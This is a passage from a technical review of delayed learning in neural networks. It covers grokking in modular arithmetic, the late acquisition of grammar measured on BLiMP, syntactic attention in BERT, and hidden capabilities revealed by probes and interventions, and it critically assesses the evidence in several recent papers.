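| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
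| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never | – |

The inverse law holds to within about 20 per cent for λ between 0.1 and 0.5, but doubling λ from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the number of steps by only 18 per cent. The delay also levelled off in the modulus 53 forks, where λ = 3 and λ = 5 gave the same result. One explanation is that strong decay removes stored answers so quickly that the time needed to build the circuit limits how short the delay can be.

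Too much weight decay stops the network from learning at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tested a network with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20 per cent with no weight decay, 27 per cent at 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. A weight decay of 1.0 works well in many larger networks, so the effect of a given value depends on the rest of the training set-up.

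### Holding the weight norm fixed

If the delay ends because the weights shrink, preventing them from shrinking should prevent generalisation. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this on MLPs learning modular addition.

They first let the networks train freely and recorded the total weight norm when held-out accuracy reached 90 per cent. For modulus 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the pairs. A value this stable looks like a threshold the network has to reach.

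They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of that value. Networks held above the supposed threshold still generalised, but later. For multiples between 0.85 and 1.15, the time to generalise grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by no more than about 15 per cent, because training soon brought the norm back.

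This rules out the explanation that the delay is simply the time the total norm takes to fall to a critical value. Competition between circuits remains possible. Rescaling shrinks or enlarges all the weights together, so the generalising circuit can still grow at the expense of stored answers while the total norm stays the same.

The exponential law covers four of the five moduli tested. Beyond a multiple of about 1.25, the delay grew more slowly than the law predicts. The law also depends on the architecture. In an attention model the exponent was about 15 instead of 7.5, and layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, weakened the link between weight norm and timing. Three of the four authors also worked on the delay-law paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

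### The same amount of data, divided differently

The existence of a critical training-set size suggests that the number of training pairs determines the length of the delay. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) kept that number the same and changed only which pairs were in the training set.

One experiment used addition modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 pairs for training. With an ordinary random split, the network grokked. The researchers then made a split that always kept a pair and its reversal together, so that if 40 + 75 was in the training set, 75 + 40 was too. With the same architecture and settings, held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten seeds. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70 per cent of reversals stayed together, compared with about 50 per cent in a random split, grokking gradually came back.

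The difference may arise partly because reversals add little information, but that can't be the whole explanation. A random half of the pairs includes about 75 per cent of the distinct sums in at least one order, while the paired split includes only 50 per cent. Yet Sivasankar's networks trained on a random 30 per cent of pairs, which covers about 51 per cent of distinct sums, and they generalised within 4,000 steps at the same modulus. The training recipe probably matters too.

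Tian and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The weight settings that give low loss on the training pairs form one region, and those that give low loss on the held-out pairs form another. If the two regions overlap only partly, the weights can enter the first region long before they reach the overlap, which produces the delay. With more training data the regions align, so the delay disappears whatever the weight decay or learning rate.

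This account does little to explain the length of the delay. Any network that groks must by definition move from weights that fit only the training pairs to weights that also fit the held-out pairs, and the account gives no formula for how long that takes. The split experiment is more useful than the theory behind it, because it shows that the number of training pairs is not enough to predict whether a network will generalise.

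### Model size as a race

A small network may have no delay because it learns the rule before it has time to memorise the training data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, separately measured how fast small transformers memorise and how fast they learn the rule, using modular division with half of all pairs for training.

The generalisation time is the number of epochs until held-out accuracy reaches 99 per cent. For the memorisation time, Song and Ye trained the same network on an equally large set of random answers, where there is no rule to learn, until it got 99 per cent of them right. They found that memorisation time depends on how much of the network's storage capacity the data would fill:

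memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

Here f is the information in the answers divided by the network's capacity, an estimated 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. A network with 200,000 parameters has f ≈ 0.28 and should need about 260 epochs to memorise that much information. With a million parameters, f falls to about 0.055 and the expected time drops to about 22 epochs.

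Generalisation also gets faster as networks grow, but not by as much. The smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise everything. Delays became consistent only at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

Song and Ye fitted the two curves on primes up to 139. By extrapolating them, they predicted that above a prime of about 168, networks of no size would grok consistently, meaning with a delay in all ten seeds. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked consistently.

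They don't regard 168 as an exact boundary. Under the ten-seed criterion, a network size with nine delayed runs and one immediate success counts as inconsistent, so individual networks can still grok past the predicted limit. The measurements are also somewhat circular, because a network may memorise some pairs while its generalisation time is being counted. Still, the race explains why changing only the size of a network can remove the delay, which weight decay alone doesn't explain.

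### Delays without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. Yet Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without any, as did 20 per cent of the tiny networks trained at λ = 0. The removal of stored answers by weight decay can't explain those cases.

One alternative is that the network starts with poor features and takes a long time to learn better ones. A network whose weights move only slightly behaves almost like a linear model built on its randomly initialised features. Those features may be enough to fit the training pairs but not to generalise. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises work by Kumar and colleagues (2024) that demonstrated this delay using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The delay depended mainly on how well the initial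 features suited the task and how quickly they changed. It appeared only with an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to learn useful features eventually but little enough that it could fit the training set without them.

This account also fits better with networks that generalise while their weight norm is growing. Truong, Doan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers have found such networks on image and text tasks. The account does not easily explain the last part of the delay in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, where the hidden features were good enough for addition more than 3,000 updates before the network's output was. In those networks, slow feature learning could explain only the delay before the features became good enough.

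Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can reduce its loss further by scaling up all its output scores, which doesn't change any answer. Without weight decay, the scores keep growing until rounding errors interfere. In 32-bit arithmetic with 113 possible answers, a lead of about 22 over every other score makes the right answer's probability round to exactly 1. The loss on that pair is then zero, and learning stalls.

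Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the function that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids the rounding problem. Networks could then grok without regularisation. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the weights made them generalise quickly. On this account, weight decay helps by stopping the scores from growing too large, and a network that never generalises at λ = 0 may have stopped learning. That could explain why some set-ups grok without weight decay and others don't, but it doesn't by itself explain why the delay is inversely proportional to λ.

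### Escape through random noise

A delay can also occur when there is nothing to memorise. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, studied a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters and two features to learn. They added a penalty on the squared weights, which under some settings creates a stable state where the network has learned only one feature. Leaving that state requires the loss to rise before it can fall, so the network stays there until random variation between training batches pushes it out.

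From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started it in the state with one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. Starting with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs. The escape time followed a rule from the physics of thermally driven reactions:

ln(escape time) = a + b × (batch size / learning rate)

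Here a and b are constants, and b grows with the height of the barrier. The rule explained 99 per cent of the variation when they changed the learning rate and kept the batch size at 64.

Another experiment used only 25 noisy training examples. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. A linear network this constrained can't memorise the noise in its examples, so the gap opened and closed without a memorising solution for weight decay to remove.

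It is much less clear that this happens in modular addition, which Ersoy and Wiesner did not test. They had to place the network in the trap, and networks that started from random weights avoided it. 575-lab used every training pair at every step, so there was no variation between batches, and its modulo 113 network still took almost 10,000 steps to generalise. Sudden spikes in the training loss might push a network out of a trap instead, but they aren't enough on their own, because Tian and colleagues also saw them in the networks that never generalised.

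### Which experiments separate the accounts

Changing weight decay is the most common experiment, but it is one of the least decisive. Stronger decay removes stored answers, holds down output scores and alters the barriers in Ersoy and Wiesner's networks, so a change in the delay fits all three explanations.

The learning rate better separates the simple delay law from noise-driven escape. The delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate under the simple delay law, but changes exponentially with it under noise-driven escape. In Truong, Doan and colleagues' free-running networks at λ = 3, the time to generalise changed sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates. This is close to inverse proportionality, as were the results of the 293 runs in the delay-law paper.

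A better version of the fork experiment would measure the circuit in every branch, for example with restricted loss. If weight decay only removes stored answers, the circuit should develop on the same schedule in all branches, and only the timing of the jump in held-out accuracy should change. If the circuit also forms sooner under stronger decay, the delay law reflects both circuit formation and the removal of stored answers. Adding branches that use Prieto and colleagues' replacement function without weight decay would show how much of the effect comes from preventing runaway scores.

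No single cause explains all the delays. For networks trained on modular addition with AdamW, weight decay has the best-supported effect on the delay's length, at least over a moderate range of settings. But a delay occurs only if the network memorises faster than it generalises, which depends on its size and training data. Some networks also grok without weight decay. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several distinct mechanisms that look alike. This seems right, because many different changes can produce or remove the same pair of curves.

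## Grammar in language-model pre-training: a delay without repeated training examples

Most explanations of the delay in modular addition start with a network that fits a fixed set of training examples. A language model in pre-training usually has no such set, because most of its training text is new and it isn't given grammar questions to learn. Muckatira and colleagues therefore sorted grammar questions by whether their key words appeared in the training text.

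### Sorting grammar questions by what the model has read

The questions come from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a minimal pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.

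For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues extracted a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of text that contains the changed word and the context needed to judge it. Here the two versions are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". They then searched for both versions in the text the model was trained on during the run, which was part of C4, a large collection of web text. A pair counted as seen if either version occurred word for word, and as unseen otherwise.

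Their main model has 60 million parameters. They trained it with three seeds for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, so 500 steps are about 50 million tokens. The lags below are between seen and unseen pairs, measured at the 80 per cent threshold.

Most of the 67 tests were unsuitable. The model did too well on 19 of them within the first 300 steps and never reached 80 per cent on another 27. Some of the rest had no critical phrase shorter than the sentence, too few seen pairs, or unseen pairs that stayed below 80 per cent. Six tests remained, and five of them showed a lag:

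| Contrast | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Lag in steps, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| this sketch / this sketches | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Paula references / Paula reference | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| the students perform / the student perform | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, undefined |
| the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| there is soon to / there is willing to | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

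The undefined lag comes from a run in which accuracy on unseen pairs never reached 80 per cent. When Muckatira and colleagues shuffled the pairs into random groups, the p-value was 0.03 or lower for every lag in the table except the 100-step lag.

On the sixth test, the lag was zero with all three seeds. Muckatira and colleagues report this result but left the test out of their main analysis, which included only tests with a significant lag in at least two seeds. So five of the six suitable tests showed a delay, and those six are a small and unusual part of BLiMP.

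It isn't clear how much the lags depend on the threshold. Muckatira and colleagues give the lag only at 80 per cent, but for one seed they also list the step at which the unseen pairs reached other thresholds. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 per cent moves that point by 100 steps on the "Paula references" test, 500 on the "students perform" test and 800 on the "mushroom went" test. The lags could shift by similar amounts unless the point for seen pairs moves just as far.

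Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally also learned seen pairs before unseen ones. On most tests, the smallest model reached 80 per cent on unseen pairs before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns sooner. But they trained the largest model with half the learning rate of the other two, which could explain the difference by itself.

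### Are the seen phrases simply easier?

The random groups show that seen and unseen pairs differ by more than chance, but not why. A phrase is more likely to appear in 200 million tokens if its words are common, so the words in the seen pairs are probably more common. A model could learn the agreement rule for all words at once and still do worse on unseen pairs, because it hasn't yet learned which rare words are plural.

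The scores from the start of training support this explanation. Muckatira and colleagues list accuracies at early checkpoints. These appear to be for unseen pairs, since they match the points in training at which those pairs crossed each threshold. On the "this sketch" test, they average 22 per cent over steps 100 to 300, while the whole test averages 57 per cent. If both figures describe the same run, accuracy on seen pairs was about 62 per cent. The same calculation for the "Paula references" test gives 54 per cent on unseen pairs and 82 per cent on seen ones.

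On the "Paula references" test, the seen pairs were already close to the threshold at the first few checkpoints. At step 100, the model had read only about 10 million tokens, and its training loss of 7.59 was probably not much better than it could achieve from word frequencies alone, so it is unlikely to have memorised hundreds of phrases. A preference for common word forms could have produced the right answer on many seen pairs without memorisation or grammar.

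The sixth test also fits this explanation. It changes the determiner instead of the noun, as in "those horses" and "that horses". Both sentences contain the same noun, so the noun's frequency mostly cancels out, and the lag was zero. This is only weak evidence, because there is only one such test.

A general preference for singular or plural forms could also create a lag. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tested subject-verb agreement in ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, whatever the subject. Such a model would score about 50% on a balanced test under BLiMP's scoring. But if plurals were correct more often among unseen pairs than among seen ones, the model would do better on the seen pairs without having learned anything from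 them.

Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving credit only if the model chose both "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that always prefers the singular then scores zero. No model reached 2 per cent accuracy on this measure by step 512, but the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent at step 2,000. Rescoring BLiMP in a similar way would show how much of the lag comes from a preference for one form.

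The definition of "seen" makes memorisation harder to detect. A phrase that first appears at step 1,900 counts as seen at step 300, before the model has trained on it. A pair also counts as seen if only its ungrammatical version appears, which can easily happen in correct English. "Student perform" occurs in "help the student perform", and training on it should make the model more likely to choose the wrong answer. Both problems would weaken the measured effect of training on the right phrase, but an advantage for common words would remain.

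"Unseen" also applies only to the exact phrase. A model that has never read "Paula references" has read thousands of other singular subjects followed by singular verbs, so the experiment tests whether the model can extend a pattern to new words. It does not test how the model handles a rule it has never encountered. Muckatira and colleagues make this limitation clear.

The most convincing test would assign exposure at random. Researchers could randomly pick half of the phrases, remove every passage containing them from the training text, and train a model on the rest. A second run would remove the other half instead. Common and rare words would then be spread evenly across the two groups, so any remaining lag would have to come from reading the phrases. Without training new models, researchers could use the existing checkpoints to compare seen and unseen pairs whose words are equally common.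 They could also check whether accuracy on a phrase rises soon after the model first reads it.

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) comes closer to this standard. The researchers pre-trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, several times to isolate the effect of verb frequency on agreement. They concluded that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but has trouble when strong patterns in its training text favour the wrong form, and when estimating whether words are singular or plural. This is the pattern to expect if unseen pairs lag because their words are rare.

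Some evidence also suggests that models start with particular words and move on to general categories. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the internal features of a Pythia model at different checkpoints. After 128 million tokens, the features related to grammar mostly responded to specific tokens and unusual cases. By 4 billion tokens, some responded to whole groups of words, such as plural quantifiers like "many". Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so 4 billion tokens is close to step 2,000, when Yao and colleagues found that agreement was in place. This doesn't show that the lag comes from memorisation, because a feature that responds to one word is not a memorised phrase.

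### What changes inside the models

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for internal changes that accompany the rise on unseen pairs. For each pair, they computed a "concept vector" by subtracting the model's internal representation of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one. They averaged these vectors over the seen pairs and checked whether unseen grammatical sentences lay further in that direction than ungrammatical ones.

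Separation improved most clearly on the "this sketch", "Paula references" and "there is" tests. On the "mushroom went" test, the sentences were already separable early in training. On the "students perform" test, separation stayed near chance even though accuracy on the unseen pairs passed 80 per cent in two runs. A model can evidently answer correctly even when no single average direction in its final layer marks grammatical sentences.

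The concept vectors also became more varied. Muckatira and colleagues measured this with effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p log p)

Here each p is one direction's share of the total strength of the vectors. The effective rank is 1 if all the strength lies in one direction, and 10 if the strength is spread equally over ten directions. Effective rank was higher after generalisation than at step 100 on all five tests, so the model had not reduced each grammatical contrast to a single direction.

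The changes in attention were concentrated in a few of the model's 64 heads. On the "this sketch" test, one early-layer head's attention weight from the noun to "this" rose by about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the "Paula references" and "mushroom went" tests, where the verb has to be matched with its subject, the same later-layer head had the largest increase, and its weight on the subject rose by 0.35 on each. In most of the other heads, the weight from "references" to "Paula" fell.

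These results are hard to link to generalisation in particular, because the "before" checkpoint is always step 100 and the "after" checkpoint falls between steps 600 and 1,100, depending on the test. The comparison therefore covers nearly everything the model learned early on. The paper also reports that the model became much better at predicting the unseen grammatical phrases before generalisation and improved little afterwards. This is hard to link to generalisation too, because three quarters of the fall in overall training loss between steps 100 and 2,000 had also happened by step 600. A comparison that started when accuracy on the seen pairs reached 80 per cent would be more informative, as would removing the heads to see whether accuracy on unseen pairs drops.

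Yao and colleagues intervened on their models' components and found that the circuit for subject-verb agreement kept changing long after the behaviour had settled. In the billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. The number of neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. By the end, 18 neurons and one head could carry most of the agreement signal.

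This resembles the cleanup phase in modular addition, but it didn't improve the score. The model's accuracy fell from 99.0 per cent at step 2,000 to 94.8 per cent at the end of training. The remaining errors were in sentences where another noun, different in number from the subject, came before the verb.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* measures a different delay, between the appearance of attention structure that links grammatically related words and the appearance of behaviour that may depend on it. It doesn't separate seen from unseen phrases, so it doesn't measure a generalisation lag. For each type of relation, such as that between an adjective and its noun, the researchers chose the attention head that identified the related word most often. They then calculated the share of all relations that these heads got right.

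They dated each change to the checkpoint where the curve bends upwards most sharply, which marks the start of a rise:

bend at t = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling. Both rises remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores. A later paper, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), uses the attention structure together with induction heads to identify an early transition in pre-training.

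To test whether the structure matters for grammar, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
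|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression removed the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. Worse text prediction alone doesn't explain this, because the model with promoted structure had a much higher loss and still did as well on BLiMP as the normal model. When the researchers shifted the timing of the structure, grammatical ability still rose after the structure appeared. This is better causal evidence than the attention changes in Muckatira and colleagues' models.

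The paper's claim that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is still too strong. The suppressed models scored 62 to 67 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to handle some of the grammar. Related words also tend to be close together, so the penalty discourages attention to nearby words in general, and the suppressed model did attend less to them. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would show whether grammar or distance matters.

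More structure doesn't seem to improve grammatical ability. Promoting the structure gave no clear gain on BLiMP, and its strength did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their seed. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of structure, and all 25 had enough.

Suppressing the structure also revealed a second strategy that competes with it, somewhat as circuits compete in modular addition. Around step 6,000, the suppressed model's loss fell sharply as the model became better at using distant words. If suppression ended before this point, the structure formed as usual or even sooner, but after prolonged suppression it never rose sharply. Models did worst when suppression ended while the other strategy was emerging. The small benefit of suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps had disappeared by step 300,000.

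In ordinary pre-training, the number of steps and the amount of text increase together, so either could trigger the structure. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová separated the two in *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes. The structure was weak with little data and emerged sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention model, they found that heads specialise at critical amounts of data, and that strong patterns need less data than weak ones.

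The sudden rise in BERT may therefore depend partly on how much text the model has been trained on. But Catteau and colleagues measured each BERT model at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. If the structure formed only after a model had begun to overfit a small dataset, as a generalising circuit can in modular addition, they would have missed it.

### When the early preference is wrong

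A sharp change in a grammar score can also mark the start of a lasting error. Manna and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on repeated passes over a collection of 100 million words. On 24 of the 67 BLiMP tests, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. By the last five checkpoints, it favoured the grammatical sentences on one of these tests but still favoured the ungrammatical ones on the other 23. The model did not switch from a correct early preference to a wrong late one on any test.

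One persistent error involves pairs like "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and "Patrick is about to talk to". Only the first is grammatical, because "about to talk to" needs an object after it. To tell them apart, the model has to connect the end of the sentence with a word near the beginning. In a large collection of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", so a model that used only neighbouring words would give the wrong sentence a higher probability.

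Manna and colleagues propose that the errors arise because, early in training, the model relies mainly on which word tends to follow which. In their account, if these statistics favour the wrong sentence, the model forms a preference that later training only slowly corrects. They judged 14 of the 24 tests suitable for checking this idea, and 12 of those fitted it. Among the tests on which the model was right from early on, they judged 30 suitable, and all 30 fitted.

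These counts overstate the evidence. Manna and colleagues made the judgements by hand, knowing which tests the model had failed, and also chose which tests to set aside. They planned to test the explanation properly by building a model of word pairs from the same training text. The explanation would be much more convincing if that model's preferences matched OPT's early errors on all the tests, including those set aside.

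It is also too early to say that the model was stuck. Manna and colleagues followed one seed for 30,800 steps, but they had set the learning rate to rise for the first 32,000. The period they call late in training was therefore still warm-up, when updates are smaller than they would later become. The finished model was less accurate on BLiMP overall than every system they compared it with, including a simple statistical model that uses only five words at a time. More training might have corrected many of the errors.

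The changepoint methods assign dates to incorrect preferences as well as correct ones. On a test of questions such as those beginning with "who" or "what", one method placed the change at step 350 and the other at step 9,750, but the model still preferred the ungrammatical sentences at the end of training.

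## Abilities present before the usual test shows them

Training accuracy rises too early to date the birth of modular addition, but a score can also rise too late. If a test fails to draw out an ability the model already has, the score stays low, and the birth window falls at the point where the test starts working.

### Asking for a small blue circle

The image-generation experiments in the 2024 paper *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* are the clearest example. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided here by a few numbers for colour and size. The researchers trained the model on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles. A separate classifier judged the colour and size of the results.

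The researchers tracked training in what they call concept space, a chart with one axis for each property. At each checkpoint, they plotted how often the model got the colour right against how often it got the size right. A perfect model would be in the corner where both are 100 per cent, but the model didn't move straight there. When red and blue were easy to tell apart, it first drew large blue circles, which were in its training data, and then turned sharply towards small blue ones. When the sizes were easier to tell apart than the colours, it drew small red circles first.

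The order depends on how much the picture changes when a property changes, which the researchers call the concept signal:

concept signal = |∂(picture) / ∂(property)|

Increasing the contrast between the colours or the gap between the sizes strengthened the signal for that property, and the model learned it sooner.

They also tried two other ways of asking for small blue circles:

- Over-prompting exaggerates the colour in the description. If the training description of blue had red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the over-prompt went as far as (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
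- A latent intervention takes the model's internal encoding of the description, h, and adds some "blue" and subtracts some "large": h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large.

Both methods produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five seeds. Plain prompts produced them only from about step 8,000, and only in some seeds. The path in concept space also turns at about step 6,000.

For over-prompting, the researchers tried five colour strengths at each checkpoint and reported the best result, which could make the method look more effective than it is. But even this search found nothing before the turn. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its description more closely, didn't help before the turn either. The model evidently gained something around step 6,000 that neither method could draw out earlier.

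The model had learned to draw small blue circles, but it could not yet do so on an ordinary request. In some seeds, this was because it still had trouble reading the description. When the researchers put the finished model's description encoder into earlier checkpoints, plain prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. In other seeds the swap didn't help, so trouble reading the description doesn't fully explain the delay.

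The usual test can fail to show an ability even by the end of training. In an experiment with photographs of faces, a model trained on men with and without hats and on women without hats. It never learned to produce women with hats from plain prompts in 2 million steps, but its accuracy under a latent intervention began to rise at around step 500,000.

The researchers argue that this differs from grokking partly because the change is sudden even inside the model. This part of their argument is weak, because their evidence for suddenness is itself an accuracy curve. The second readout in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also showed that a grokking network can have good features well before it can use them.

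### Information that a probe can read

Researchers often use a probe to look for hidden abilities in language models. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. But because the probe is trained on right answers, it may itself learn the task.

Billa trained probes at each checkpoint of his small transformers. At the last checkpoint before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, the model got 43 per cent of the sums right and the probe scored 75 per cent. Most or all of this gap could come from the scoring rather than from hidden knowledge, because the model had to get the whole answer right, while the probe was scored on one character at a time. If each digit is right 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers are entirely right.

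It can't explain the gap on copying five digits, where the model scored zero and the probe 81 per cent. But the digits to be copied are in the input, and a probe may be able to read them from almost any network's activity. Billa notes that on some tasks, probes do well even on a model with random weights.

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used stricter controls. He trained 30-million-parameter models on questions about an invented world that required following a chain of relations from one entity to another. One model received the questions as symbols and another as English-like sentences. There were 40 possible answers, and Lam-Muir probed only questions that the model hadn't yet answered correctly.

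| Accuracy | Symbols | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Baseline from how common each answer is | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With symbols, the trained model clearly encoded some information about answers it couldn't yet give. With sentences, the probe beat the frequency baseline by less than one percentage point, though a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.013. The probe's correct predictions covered only 21 of the 40 answers with symbols and 16 with sentences, so the results fall far short of showing that the model contained the answers but couldn't output them.

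Lam-Muir decided against repeating the probe at successive checkpoints to track its accuracy, because a question leaves the test as soon as the model answers it correctly. If the easier questions leave first, the probe's accuracy could fall while the model's representations improve. He looked for a fixed set of questions that stayed eligible for even two consecutive checkpoints and still covered all 40 answers at least twice, but found none. Anyone who dates an ability by probing "not yet solved" questions faces the same problem and could not detect it from the resulting curve.

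### Readable, but is it used?

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is there, so finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. It used AUROC to measure how well a probe separated the two classes of example in simple tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.99 from the first checkpoint, step 1,000. In the four models for which Xun lists the figures, the model's own output scored between 0.52 and 0.65 at that step and between 0.71 and 0.97 at the end of training.

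He then pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that the probe had found and measured how far the right answer gained on its best rival. For comparison, he made pushes of the same size in random directions:

z = (effect of the push − average effect of random pushes) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z stayed between −2 and 2. Four of the other five values were negative, meaning that the push towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive, for the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect had gone by the next checkpoint.

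About two of 48 results would fall outside that range by chance, so the single positive result is no evidence of a usable direction. The four negative results are harder to attribute to chance because they all come early in training.

Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it becomes causal. The claim that it becomes readable early has some support, but Xun did not test a probe on an untrained network, so the early scores could reflect the wording of the prompts more than anything the model had learned. There is very little evidence that it becomes causal later, because the direction did not become reliably causal in any model. Xun also preregistered two hypotheses about how the onset would shift with model size and with training time, and the results for both were indeterminate. A smaller replication on OLMo-2 models pointed the same way as the main study, but Xun rated it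 "weak" under his own rules.

The null results also don't show that the models didn't use the information. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's output separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.97, so some internal signal must have been driving it, yet z at that checkpoint was −0.56. The push had missed a signal that the model was using, perhaps because the model used a different direction from the one the probe found. It could just as easily have missed one at step 1,000.

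### A collapse that comes before everything

Other researchers have looked for an internal change that signals an ability without showing what the ability is. Billa computed RankMe on the final layer's activity for 200 examples of a task. RankMe uses the effective-rank formula, exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is one direction's singular value (its strength) divided by the sum of all the singular values.

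Across all six model sizes and all eight tasks, RankMe fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every model size. On the three tasks that Billa calls hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the low point came before the model acquired the task in all 18 cases at the middle level of difficulty, and in all 54 with three seeds. Billa counts a task as acquired after three consecutive checkpoints at 50 per cent.

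These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The models acquired the hard tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900 in the main runs, so anything that happened in the first 1,000 steps would have preceded all 18. Learning-rate warm-up ended at step 1,000 in every run, so by this standard it would also count as a perfect precursor. Billa also sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them relative to the early upheaval, so the order partly follows from the definition. Another of his tables gives a rate of 89 per cent at two model sizes, probably because it includes the easier versions of the three tasks, which larger models learned sooner.

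The 18 cases are also not independent. Each model learned all its tasks together, so its three hard tasks share one early collapse. At most, three hard tasks per model size can show that the collapse is not a late by-product of learning them, but not that it is necessary or predicts anything. The smallest model's activity on multiplication collapsed like the others, but the model never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers. Among the hard tasks, the depth of the collapse didn't predict which one the model would learn first.

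Billa also froze one layer at a time during the first 1,000 steps of the smallest model. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. He accepts that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

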